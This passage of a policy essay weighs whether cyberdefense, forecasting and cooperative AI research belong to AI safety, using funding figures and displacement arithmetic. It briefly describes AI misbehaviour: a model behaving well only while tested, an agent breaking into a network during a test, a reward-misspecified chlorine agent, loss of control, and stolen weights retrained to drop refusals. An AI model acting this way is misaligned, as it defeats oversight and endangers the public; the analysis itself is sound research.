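Suppose a team wants to build a detector for stealthy AI intruders. A critic might count the detector as general security, while a defender might count it as part of the niche. Even if they agreed about the formula, the importance of the problem and the team's chance of success, they could still differ by a factor of 400 about the value of the grant.

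The relevant spending is whatever would achieve the same result without the grant. A hospital's antivirus subscription is part of general security spending, but it won't produce a method for recognizing AI agents by how they explore a network. A security company's research on such agents might, so it should count. If a project would improve antivirus software, most of the antivirus industry's budget is relevant, and the critic's estimate is much closer to the truth.

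The funder also has to consider how those already paying would respond. If a foundation buys an intrusion detector for a bank that was about to buy one itself, the purchase mostly saves the bank money.

### Spending on cyberdefense

The market research company Gartner (2025) estimated worldwide spending on general security at $193 billion in 2024 and projected $213 billion for 2025. Its latest forecast, as reported by Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027. These figures measure what customers pay for security, including many subscriptions and services, so they are weak evidence of research budgets.

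In a second forecast, Gartner (2026) covers a narrower market, the products that companies buy to secure their AI systems. It expects that market to grow 68.7 percent in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. By the method used in the table, an extra dollar there would do about a fourteenth as much good as one in the $200 million field. That discount is large, but far smaller than the one for general security.

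In an essay from before the current generation of AI models, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described heavy venture capital investment in AI for cyberdefense. But it also cited its director's estimate that only about 1 percent of AI research spending went to security, and called that share far too low.

Governments have paid for research as well as products. DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest with $29.5 million in total prizes, to build programs that find and repair software flaws without human help (DARPA, 2024). The organizers planted flaws in real open-source software and scored each program on how quickly it produced working patches and how accurate its reports were.

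The final results, in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), were much better than those of the semifinal a year earlier:

| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The programs in the final also found 18 real flaws, and they wrote patches for both real and planted ones. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. The contest supports the high score that Hendrycks gave cyberdefense for tractability. It also weakens the case for his neglectedness score, since a military agency paid for almost exactly the research he wanted, for reasons that had nothing to do with misaligned AI.

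AI companies were minor sponsors of the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in prepaid credits for using their models. Their later programs were far larger. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, and committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

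OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered defenders $10 million in credits. Then, in September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access to the company's cyber models, along with training and technical support. The program gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source developers. OpenAI wants them to use the subsidy within about six months.

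A billion dollars in subsidized access may cost OpenAI much less than a billion dollars in cash, because OpenAI sets the price of its own models. Many recipients may also become customers. But these programs supply the computing power that was scarce in 2022, so Hendrycks's reason for calling cyberdefense neglected is now much weaker.

### Open-source software and other public goods

Supporters of cyberdefense research can reply that existing spending leaves large gaps, because companies mostly pay to protect themselves. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Markets tend to provide too little of such goods because each user hopes someone else will pay.

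Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free software library, and a flaw in it will cost each of them $500 on average. Fixing the flaw would cost $20,000 and save the companies $500,000 altogether, but none of them would spend $20,000 to save $500. If one very large company stood to lose $50,000, it would pay for the fix and the others would benefit for free. This may be partly why Amazon, Google and Microsoft take part in Project Glasswing. It also suggests that libraries with many small users and no large one get the least help.

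Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some evidence of the gap. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies using an Anthropic product to scan their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies owning the code they were fixing.

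The two figures are not directly comparable. Many of the maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its finder publishes it, and some may have released patches without announcing them. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the companies found or how serious they were. Still, requests to slow down are hard to explain unless the maintainers were short of time.

All seven finalists in DARPA's contest published their programs for anyone to use, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Adapting a program to other people's computers and keeping it working brings little of the money and prestige that winning a contest does. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams to integrate the technology into real software, but that is less than 5 percent of the prize money.

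These cases also show that earlier spending can make further spending more valuable rather than less. Money for finding flaws can raise the value of money for fixing them, because unfixed flaws pile up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) accordingly plans to shift support toward disclosing and fixing flaws and getting the patches installed. A funder who looked only at total spending on cyberdefense would think the field had plenty of money and overlook the maintainers who can't keep up.

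The money has gone mainly to computing, though, and the maintainers' scarcest resource is their own time. Anthropic's $4 million in donations is about 3 percent of the combined value of its donations and credits. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists $2.5 million of those donations for two open-source security groups and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. A philanthropist might therefore still achieve a lot by paying experienced programmers to review patches, despite the companies' large commitments.

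Water and electricity utilities have too little reason to prevent attacks, because residents suffer much of the harm when service is cut off. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time for better security. Anthropic (2026) now offers some of them on-site engineers as well as models. Such programs fill part of the gap, but the companies could end them, and a utility will still need security staff after its credits run out.

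The public-goods reply gives a funder good reason to support the upkeep of widely used free software, but very little reason to support a better intrusion detector for banks, which can pay for one and keep the benefit. It is also an argument about who should pay for security, and much of the work it favors is ordinary maintenance and training, so a funder could accept the whole argument without paying for any new machine learning research.

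### Spending on forecasting

The claim that few people care about superforecasting was already a little too strong in 2022. The US intelligence agencies' research office funded a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which helped identify the first superforecasters. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has since given several million dollars each to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

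Research on AI forecasting receives far less money than cyberdefense. Metaculus offered $120,000 in prizes for its first four contests for forecasting bots, which began in 2024. DARPA's cyberdefense prizes were about 250 times as large. Even if research on AI forecasting received $100 million a year from all sources, that would be only about 0.04% of the security market.

Commercial interest in forecasting has grown quickly, however. In October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Google DeepMind and xAI have built systems that compete with superforecasters. Most of the Polymarket money will presumably go to a trading business, but traders will also pay for better forecasting tools, and companies can sell the same tools to governments.

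Traders want forecasts about questions on which they can make money, such as who will win an election or which company will have the best AI model next month. Betting markets on these questions produce useful probabilities as a by-product. Traders have less reason to ask how often AI agents under test will break into outside systems, or whether a proposed safety rule would reduce such incidents. A good answer to either question would help many governments and developers, but none of them would gain enough individually to pay what the answer is worth to all of them.

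Forecasting should score lower on neglectedness than it did in 2022, unless the research concerns questions that markets are likely to ignore. It has become more tractable since then, but a funder is also more likely to get a useful forecasting system without paying for its development.

### Spending on cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main charity devoted to this strand, started in 2021 with an endowment of $15 million. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $1.5 million a year for grants and all other expenses. Universities and AI companies also study groups of agents. If they spend twenty times as much on cooperation failures among AI agents, the total would be about $32 million a year. That is close to what DARPA offered in prizes for a single contest, and about 1/8,000 of the security market.

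A critic could reach a much larger figure by counting more kinds of work. Economists have studied bargaining for decades, and carmakers spend heavily on teaching self-driving cars to merge into traffic. Some of that work substitutes for research on cooperative AI. But a carmaker mainly wants its own cars to drive well, so it has less reason to study what happens when they meet a competitor's. If a defender of cyberdefense may exclude antivirus subscriptions, a defender of cooperative AI may also exclude work that wouldn't prevent failures among AI agents.

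Companies will pay for some cooperation research as they use more AI agents. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent can't reach a deal with a supplier, both companies lose money. Each therefore has a reason to make its own agent a better negotiator, but little reason to pay for methods that help agents everywhere settle disputes, since its competitors would benefit as well.

The incentives to fund research on detecting collusion are worse. Shops profit when their pricing agents collude, so they have no commercial reason to fund this research. A competition authority might, but it would have to know such collusion was possible before it could ask for the money.

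The objection is therefore weakest against cooperative AI. Existing spending is small, and private buyers have little reason to fund the parts of the work that matter most for safety. But the research may not succeed even if it is funded, and Hendrycks gave it only one out of three for tractability. Experiments have since become easier in one respect, because researchers can put ready-made language models into a bargaining game instead of training agents from scratch. It is much less certain that the results will carry over to agents with real money and long histories of dealing with one another.

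Neglectedness scores can change how these fields rank. Hendrycks did not multiply the 2022 scores, but doing so gives cyberdefense 18, forecasting 12 and cooperative AI 9. If general cyberdefense scored one for neglectedness instead of three, its product would fall to 6, moving it from first place to last. This calculation is rough because a scale from one to three can't represent budgets that differ by a factor of thousands, and the fall would be much larger if it used real budgets.

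### Funding for AI safety and alignment

The same test applies to the work that critics would rather fund. AI safety was a very small field until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which concentrates on risks from advanced AI, cites an estimate by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, keeps a list of the main AI safety funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, with $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is next, with nothing in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026. The list totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

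These totals are approximate. Some funders give money through others on the list, so a few grants appear twice. The totals also include some spending on other causes. For example, Manifund's list has the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole budget, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86 percent of the roughly $34 million the fund gave in 2025 went to AI. The totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, because the list covers only philanthropic funders.

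Alignment gets only part of this money, which also pays for policy work and training courses. One of the larger programs specifically for alignment is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It has since grown to £27 million and announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, though it also employs its own alignment researchers. That contribution is less than a hundredth of what OpenAI said its September commitment to cyberdefense was worth.

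Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research. Customers won't buy a coding agent that ignores their instructions, so every developer works on making its models follow instructions. A critic who would leave bank security to the banks should also leave this part of alignment to the developers. The case for philanthropy is stronger for problems that customers don't notice, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

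Funding for AI safety has grown about 46-fold since 2019, if the two estimates are accurate. If returns fall in proportion to spending, an extra dollar now does about a forty-sixth as much good as it did then, unless the problem has since become more important or more tractable. Lower returns are a reason to choose grants more carefully, but they don't make alignment or cyberdefense any less a part of AI safety.

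## The objection that it displaces work on misaligned goals

A cyberdefense project can set AI safety back if its funding would otherwise have paid for better work on alignment. This is true even if the project addresses a danger specific to AI, adds safety that better models would not bring, and has no other possible funder. Critics worry that this happens often, arguing that alignment gets a smaller share of the field's resources as more kinds of work count as AI safety.

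Alignment researchers have faced a similar complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. People who study present harms, such as biased software, object that talk of existential risk takes talent, money and attention away from those harms. Anyone who answers that the field can grow to cover both needs a reason to treat the complaint about cyberdefense differently.

### The argument and its conditions

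The argument has three premises:

1. The money, researchers, credit and attention available for AI safety are limited.
2. Calling the three strands AI safety directs some of these resources to them.
3. At least part of what the strands receive would otherwise have gone to alignment.

If all three premises are true, the wider label leaves less money or credit for alignment work. The premise about limits holds only if the total doesn't rise when more work counts as AI safety. The premise about what would otherwise have happened holds only if whoever hands out the money or credit accepts cyberdefense, forecasting or cooperation research in place of alignment work.

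Suppose a foundation spends $2 million of its annual AI safety budget on an intrusion detector. If it would otherwise have spent that money on alignment, alignment loses $2 million. If it would have split the money evenly between alignment and policy research, alignment loses $1 million. If a defense ministry pays for the detector instead, alignment probably loses nothing, even if the ministry calls the project AI safety, because the ministry was never going to fund alignment.

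Displacement can happen through four channels, each with its own conditions:

| Channel | What must be limited | What must be interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A funder's budget for AI safety | Grants for alignment and grants for the strands |
| Researchers | The number of people able and willing to do safety research | Careers in alignment and careers in the strands |
| Credit | The amount of safety work an organization needs to show | Alignment and cyberdefense in the eyes of its audience |
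| Attention | The time that policymakers give to AI risk | Concern about misaligned models and concern about hackers |

Cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research differ in what they take from alignment research. Cyberdefense gets most of its money from security budgets and most of its people from security careers, so it probably takes little of either from alignment. But it is the most likely of the three to take credit and attention, because hackers are a familiar threat and the sums involved are large. Forecasting research has relied partly on the same philanthropists as alignment, so a grant for one may well come at the expense of the other. Cooperative AI also shares some funders with alignment, and it appeals to people who might otherwise have studied the goals of single agents, but it is too small to have taken many of them.

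### How much growth makes up for a shift

Alignment need not end up worse off, because the wider label may also enlarge the pool. Suppose 100 researchers all work on alignment. A share s of the pool then moves to the strands, while the pool grows by a fraction g. Alignment now has 100 × (1 + g) × (1 − s) researchers, and it has lost nobody if

(1 + g) × (1 − s) = 1, which gives g = s ÷ (1 − s)

If 20 percent of the pool moves, the pool has to grow by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percent. It then contains 125 researchers, and 80 percent of 125 is 100. The growth required rises faster than the share that moves:

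| Share that moves to the strands | Growth needed for alignment to lose nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The pool has to grow more if alignment started with only part of it and the strands take money only from alignment. For example, if alignment has $50 million of a $100 million pool and the strands take $20 million from alignment, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent. At that share, the pool has to grow by 67 percent before alignment has $50 million again.

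Only funding growth caused by the wider label should count as offsetting displacement. Suppose that without the wider label, funding would have risen from $100 million to $140 million, all of it for alignment. If the label shifts 20 percent of funding to other work, the total has to reach $175 million for alignment to get the same $140 million. If the total reaches only $150 million, alignment gets $120 million, which is $20 million less than without the shift, so a defender who concluded that 50 percent growth was more than enough would be wrong.

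AI safety funding is growing for reasons unrelated to whether cyberdefense counts as safety work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next wave of philanthropy to the stock market listings of two AI companies. If that money arrives, alignment may get far more than it does now, but the increase will come from share sales, not from the broader label. A fall in alignment spending would be some evidence of displacement. A rise can't rule it out, because spending can grow every year and still be lower than it would have been under a narrower label.

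### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI, the British body that ran the Zero Energy tests, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. At a security conference in Munich, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name and a team to study criminal misuse of AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, presented the move as a significant change in Britain's approach to AI safety.

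The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives critics some support. Its examples of serious risks are all ways that people might misuse AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It doesn't mention alignment or the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

Kyle insisted, however, that the institute's work "won't change". The government explicitly ruled out bias and freedom of speech, which belong more to AI ethics than to alignment. Meyer notes that weapons, along with the loss of control over a superintelligent system, had been part of the institute's purpose from the beginning. Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that follows parliamentary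 debates.

The institute's grants are better evidence than its name. It has run three relevant programs:

| Program | Announced | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million | Effects of AI on society and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Alignment |

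The systemic safety grants predate the institute's new name. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, officials said they were broadening the institute's remit to include "systemic AI safety", which they called an emerging field. Their category differs slightly from Hendrycks's, because the grants support research on how AI affects hospitals, energy grids and financial markets, while Hendrycks and his coauthors listed uses of machine learning that reduce dangers. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The institute has since chosen 20 projects and closed applications.

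The Alignment Project launched five months after the renaming with £15 million (about $20 million), a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year. The fund is now more than three times the size of the systemic safety program.

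Alignment grants therefore rose after the institute took a name that suggested other priorities. The government isn't responsible for all of that increase, because the fund's many backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The Challenge Fund's published terms don't show how much of its money goes to alignment. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists alignment and societal resilience as subjects of the same fund, without separate budgets.

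The increase may not last. In February 2026, ministers expected a second round of the Alignment Project to open that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, now says that a similar program in 2026 is "unlikely", although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A funding gap would be a loss for alignment researchers, but it would be evidence of displacement only if the money had moved to cyberdefense or other systemic work. The institute could have many other reasons for a delay.

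### The OpenAI Foundation and the AI Safety Fund

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has unusually large assets. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Much of the money is for other causes, including medical research.

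One of the foundation's main programs is "AI resilience". Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* first described it as covering AI's effects on children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who leads the program, later added cyberdefense as a fourth area. His *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until people developed insulated wires, circuit breakers and safety codes. OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba still calls alignment critical but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle".

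If the foundation had divided a fixed budget equally among three areas and then added a fourth, the share for model safety would have fallen from a third to a quarter. The budget would have had to grow by 33 percent to keep funding for model safety at the same level. The foundation hasn't said that it divides money equally, and its budget is far from fixed, so the example shows only how much growth would be enough.

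Zaremba reported that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants but gave no breakdown. If the money were divided equally, about $32 million would go to the safety of models, slightly less than the Alignment Project's £27 million. Some of the $32 million would pay for independent testing rather than alignment research. But Manifund, the charitable funding platform, listed no AI safety spending by the foundation for 2025, so almost any grant for alignment would be an increase. The foundation's alignment funding has probably risen, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

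A critic could reply that the right comparison is with a foundation whose leaders still thought as OpenAI's early staff did. Such a foundation might have put most of its resilience money into alignment. If so, the change of mind that Zaremba describes has left alignment with much less money than it would otherwise have had, even though its funding rose. But the cause would be a belief about which dangers matter, and calling the program "resilience" rather than "safety" would not have changed it. People who disagree with Zaremba need to show that alignment deserves more of the money, and pointing out that cyberdefense has joined the list doesn't show that.

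Other critics worry more about where public attention goes. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* notes that, besides giving to charity, the foundation is meant to act as a "moral compass" for the company, especially on safety and security. Its board can influence how OpenAI trains and releases its models, which few grantmakers can do. If journalists and officials judge the foundation by its gifts, they may pay less attention to how it uses that influence. Alignment could then suffer even if every grant went to alignment research, so a breakdown of the grants wouldn't address this criticism.

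The AI Safety Fund is much smaller. It began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The four companies also founded the forum, which is an industry group. The fund has supported work on cybersecurity and biosecurity, and critics might see this as companies paying for safety research that avoids harder questions about their models' goals.

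An outsider can't tell whether alignment research lost funding, because that would require knowing which alignment proposals the organizers rejected when they chose the latest projects from more than 100 proposals. The fund also aims to support independent, standardized tests of what models can do, so a grant to test whether a model can help with hacking may have replaced a grant for another test rather than one for alignment. Any loss would be modest, since the whole fund is smaller than the Alignment Project.

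### Researchers

There is less information about people than about money. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical research fell from 75 percent of the field to about 55 percent, but the number of technical researchers doubled because the field almost tripled. Defenders of a wide label hope for this pattern, but nobody knows how many technical researchers there would be if policy work had grown more slowly.

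McAleese's two totals do not show how many people moved from alignment to one of the three strands. Counts of papers suggest that few people moved to forecasting or cooperation. In Silva's study of AI conferences, the topics closest to those two strands made up about 1 percent of safety papers. If each of those papers had replaced one on alignment, growth of a little over 1 percent would have made up for the loss. The figure doesn't cover cyberdefense.

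The number of potential researchers is also less fixed than the argument assumes. Roytburg and Miller found that 20,690 people had written conference papers on AI safety or ethics, but only 4,564 of them, about 22 percent, had written more than one. Some of the others had only just started, and some publish elsewhere. Still, many evidently contribute briefly while working mostly on something else, and a funder might persuade some of them to stay.

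The Alignment Project had far more applicants than it could support. AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and funded 60. Many applications may have been unsuitable, since AISI rejected most at the first stage, but 41 of the teams invited to submit full proposals also received no funding.

When a field has more applicants than it can fund, losing a grant usually does more harm than losing a researcher. If one of the 60 teams had left to build intrusion detectors, AISI could have funded the sixty-first, perhaps with slightly worse results, but spending one team's grant on intrusion detectors would have meant one fewer alignment project. Experienced supervisors are an exception. Someone who trains five new researchers a year is hard to replace from the applicant pool, so the field could lose much more than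 one person's work if they moved to cyberdefense.

### Credit

Displacement through credit can happen without any new work on cyberdefense. Suppose a company promises to spend $100 million a year on safety and spends all of it on alignment. It then starts to count $60 million of security spending that it would have needed anyway. The company can cut its alignment budget to $40 million and still keep its promise. If it does, alignment loses $60 million because of an accounting change that does nothing to improve security.

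At least one funder already groups these kinds of work together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on models that anyone can download. One suggested project would improve a model's defensive cyber skills, such as detecting attacks, while improving its offensive skills as little as possible. Others concern alignment failures and the forecasting of risk. The program is evidence that the company counts all three subjects as safety research, but not that it does less alignment research as a result. The lab also describes each direction separately, so readers can tell them apart.

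Problems are more likely when an organization reports all its safety work as a single total. By OpenAI's own valuation, its subsidized access for cyberdefenders is worth more than a hundred times its contribution to the Alignment Project. If it reported only the sum of the two, readers couldn't tell whether the alignment contribution had doubled or disappeared. Separate figures for alignment, cyberdefense and other work would largely prevent this, however the company defines AI safety. Critics who care about credit would therefore gain more from detailed accounts than from a narrower definition.

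### Policymakers' attention

Officials have little time, so their attention can be scarcer than money. If a parliamentary committee holds one hearing on AI risk and uses it to discuss hackers, it won't ask how developers test for hidden goals. The British government's announcement of February 2025, for example, discussed misuse but not misalignment. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described a different shift, toward using advanced AI in defense and national security, and objected that the vulnerabilities of such systems could themselves endanger national security.

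Attention to one danger can also increase attention to another. For example, a committee investigating cyberattacks may hear that an AI agent broke into a company's network during a test and ask why it did so when nobody had told it to, which is a question about alignment.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various risks.

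Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. At least in this setting, people could worry more about one danger of AI without worrying less about another. Participants also worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This evidence applies to the dispute over the three strands only by analogy. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether existential risk crowds out present harms, while critics of a wide label fear that more familiar dangers will crowd out misalignment. Misalignment may be easier to crowd out, because it is more abstract and people already worry about it less. The participants were also members of the public, who could rate every risk highly, whereas a minister with a small staff and one bill to introduce has to choose. The experiments are good evidence that hearing about one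 danger doesn't automatically make people care less about another, but weak evidence about what officials do when they can act on only one.

### Whether a wider label brings people in

Hendrycks wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, which would require a broad appeal, and he hoped that appeal would add to work on misaligned goals rather than displace it. In the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that researchers who have learned to reduce existing risks will be easier to persuade about unfamiliar ones. He also warned that the community would not grow if its members sneered at people who work on near-term problems.

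He also expected a larger community to help alignment by making safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to adopt them. He thought safe models would also require many small improvements in quick succession, which "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers" could not produce alone.

Hendrycks's target of a third is still a long way off. About 3.4 percent of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller searched were on safety or on a mixture of safety and ethics. If papers are a fair guide to people, reaching the target would mean roughly ten times as much safety work. Alignment's share of safety work could then fall by 90 percent without reducing the amount of alignment work. If a wide label can produce growth on that scale, the numbers clearly support his position.

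The outcome also depends on what the newcomers do. The break-even sum assumed that they divide their work between alignment and the strands in the same proportions as everyone else. If instead a share c of them works on alignment, the growth required is

g = s ÷ c

Suppose again that 20 of 100 alignment researchers leave for the strands. If 80 percent of newcomers work on alignment, 25 newcomers are enough to replace them. If a third do, the field needs 60, and if a tenth do, it needs 200. A label that attracts many security specialists who never think about a model's goals would not make up for the loss.

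Research on the gap between AI safety and AI ethics gives some reason to doubt that people in neighboring fields mix easily. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorships were between members of the same community. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they kept the same network but assigned the labels at random.

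The separation is real but less extreme than those percentages suggest. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as mixed because they had used terms from both fields. They also stress that the links depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with random labels, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

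Hendrycks hoped that newcomers would move on to alignment, but few would if cyberdefense researchers turn out to be as separate from alignment researchers as ethics researchers are. That separation would also weaken the objection, because few alignment researchers would leave for cyberdefense and there would be less displacement to make up for.

The Alignment Project also suggests that a wide label isn't always necessary to attract outsiders. The program had "alignment" in its name, yet its 60 grants went to projects in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. Money and a well-defined set of problems may work as well as a broader category. But alignment was a much more familiar term in 2025 than in 2021, and broad research agendas may have helped spread it.

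Some newcomers would have more to offer alignment than others. Security specialists are used to opponents who hide what they are doing, which helps in studying a model that behaves well only while people are watching. People who study cooperation among AI agents already think about how to shape an agent's dispositions. Someone who builds election forecasters would have less to offer, because skill at predicting votes is little help in finding out what goals a model has.

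## The reply that catastrophe arises from the whole system

Most objections to the three strands rest on how closely the work is connected to the AI model. Defenders of a wide field expect an AI catastrophe to resemble other serious accidents, in which investigators usually find several causes, many of them outside the machine that failed.

### The argument from safety engineering

Suppose an AI agent controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks. One night it orders a dangerous dose because its developers rewarded it for killing bacteria and forgot to penalize it for using too much chlorine. An alarm sounds, but the operator ignores it because it has already gone off by mistake forty times that week. A second operator might have checked, but the company cut the night shift to keep up with a cheaper competitor, and the regulator hasn't visited in years. Changing any one of these facts might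 have prevented the accident, so calling the agent's goal the "root cause" is partly a decision about where to stop looking for causes.

Defenders generalize from such cases in four steps:

1. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes.
2. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system rather than of any one part.
3. AI models and the people and institutions around them form a complex system of this kind.
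4. Research that reduces an indirect cause of an AI catastrophe is therefore AI safety research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika take the second step from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts interact. The same mistake by the chlorine agent is harmless in a plant with an alert operator and deadly in a plant without one, so nobody can tell how safe the agent is by examining it alone.

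Hendrycks and Mazeika use this idea to argue that safety researchers shouldn't have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure back along a single chain to its first cause, so they miss causes that form a loop, where there is no first cause to find. At the waterworks, false alarms teach operators to ignore alarms, and managers respond to the missed warnings by adding more alarms, which the operators also ignore.

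Their list of indirect causes includes a weak safety culture, expensive safety features, small safety teams, poor judgment among leaders and pressure from competitors. Research on forecasting and decisions is meant to improve leaders' judgment, and elsewhere they mention model theft as a risk in how an organization operates its systems. But most of the list concerns how AI developers manage themselves, and an intrusion detector doesn't help an understaffed safety team. The argument supports research on managing AI companies at least as strongly as it supports the three strands.

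The first three steps are hard to dispute. The last one also assumes that reducing any cause of an accident makes research part of the safety field, and a critic can accept the other steps but deny that. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't go quite that far. They want researchers to discuss how their work bears on indirect causes, so they still require some link, though it can be indirect.

### The risk equation with recovery included

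The equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability leaves out what happens after an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore give a longer version:

Risk = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) ÷ Ability to cope

Treating the formula as ordinary arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why defenders value it, although its signs are not meant literally. For the waterworks, hazard is how often and how badly the agent errs, exposure is the share of the pumps it can reach, vulnerability is the chance that a pump obeys a dangerous order, and ability to cope is how well the staff can recover afterwards.

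| | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Ability to cope | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Better-aligned agent | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pumps that reject extreme doses | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Staff who can run the plant by hand | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Nobody can stop the agent | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 200 |

Improving the agent, the pumps or the staff can each halve the risk, and the equation gives no reason to choose the agent over the other two. A town that drinks the water has no reason to either, unless improving the agent costs less.

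The last row gives defenders less support. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that people's ability to cope may be zero once they lose control of a powerful AI system, and that existential catastrophes are by definition unrecoverable. Better pumps would lower the risk in that row from 200 to 100, which is still a hundred times the starting point. If the ability to cope is exactly zero, the equation has no finite answer. Training staff to recover from accidents is therefore very useful for ordinary accidents but useless for the worst ones, where only work that takes effect before people lose control can help. Such work includes alignment research, but also keeping dangerous models away from thieves.

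### A stolen model

The argument supports a particular strand only if someone can describe at least one believable way the danger it addresses could lead to catastrophe. For cyberdefense, the route starts with a well-aligned model that its developer has trained to refuse to help anyone make a pathogen. An intruder enters the company's network through a supplier's software, finds the model's weights and copies them. The intruder then retrains the copy until it stops refusing, and asks it for help making a pathogen. The original model still refuses, so the developer's alignment work has not failed in any ordinary sense. In another version, the intruder secretly changes the original model's instructions instead of copying it.

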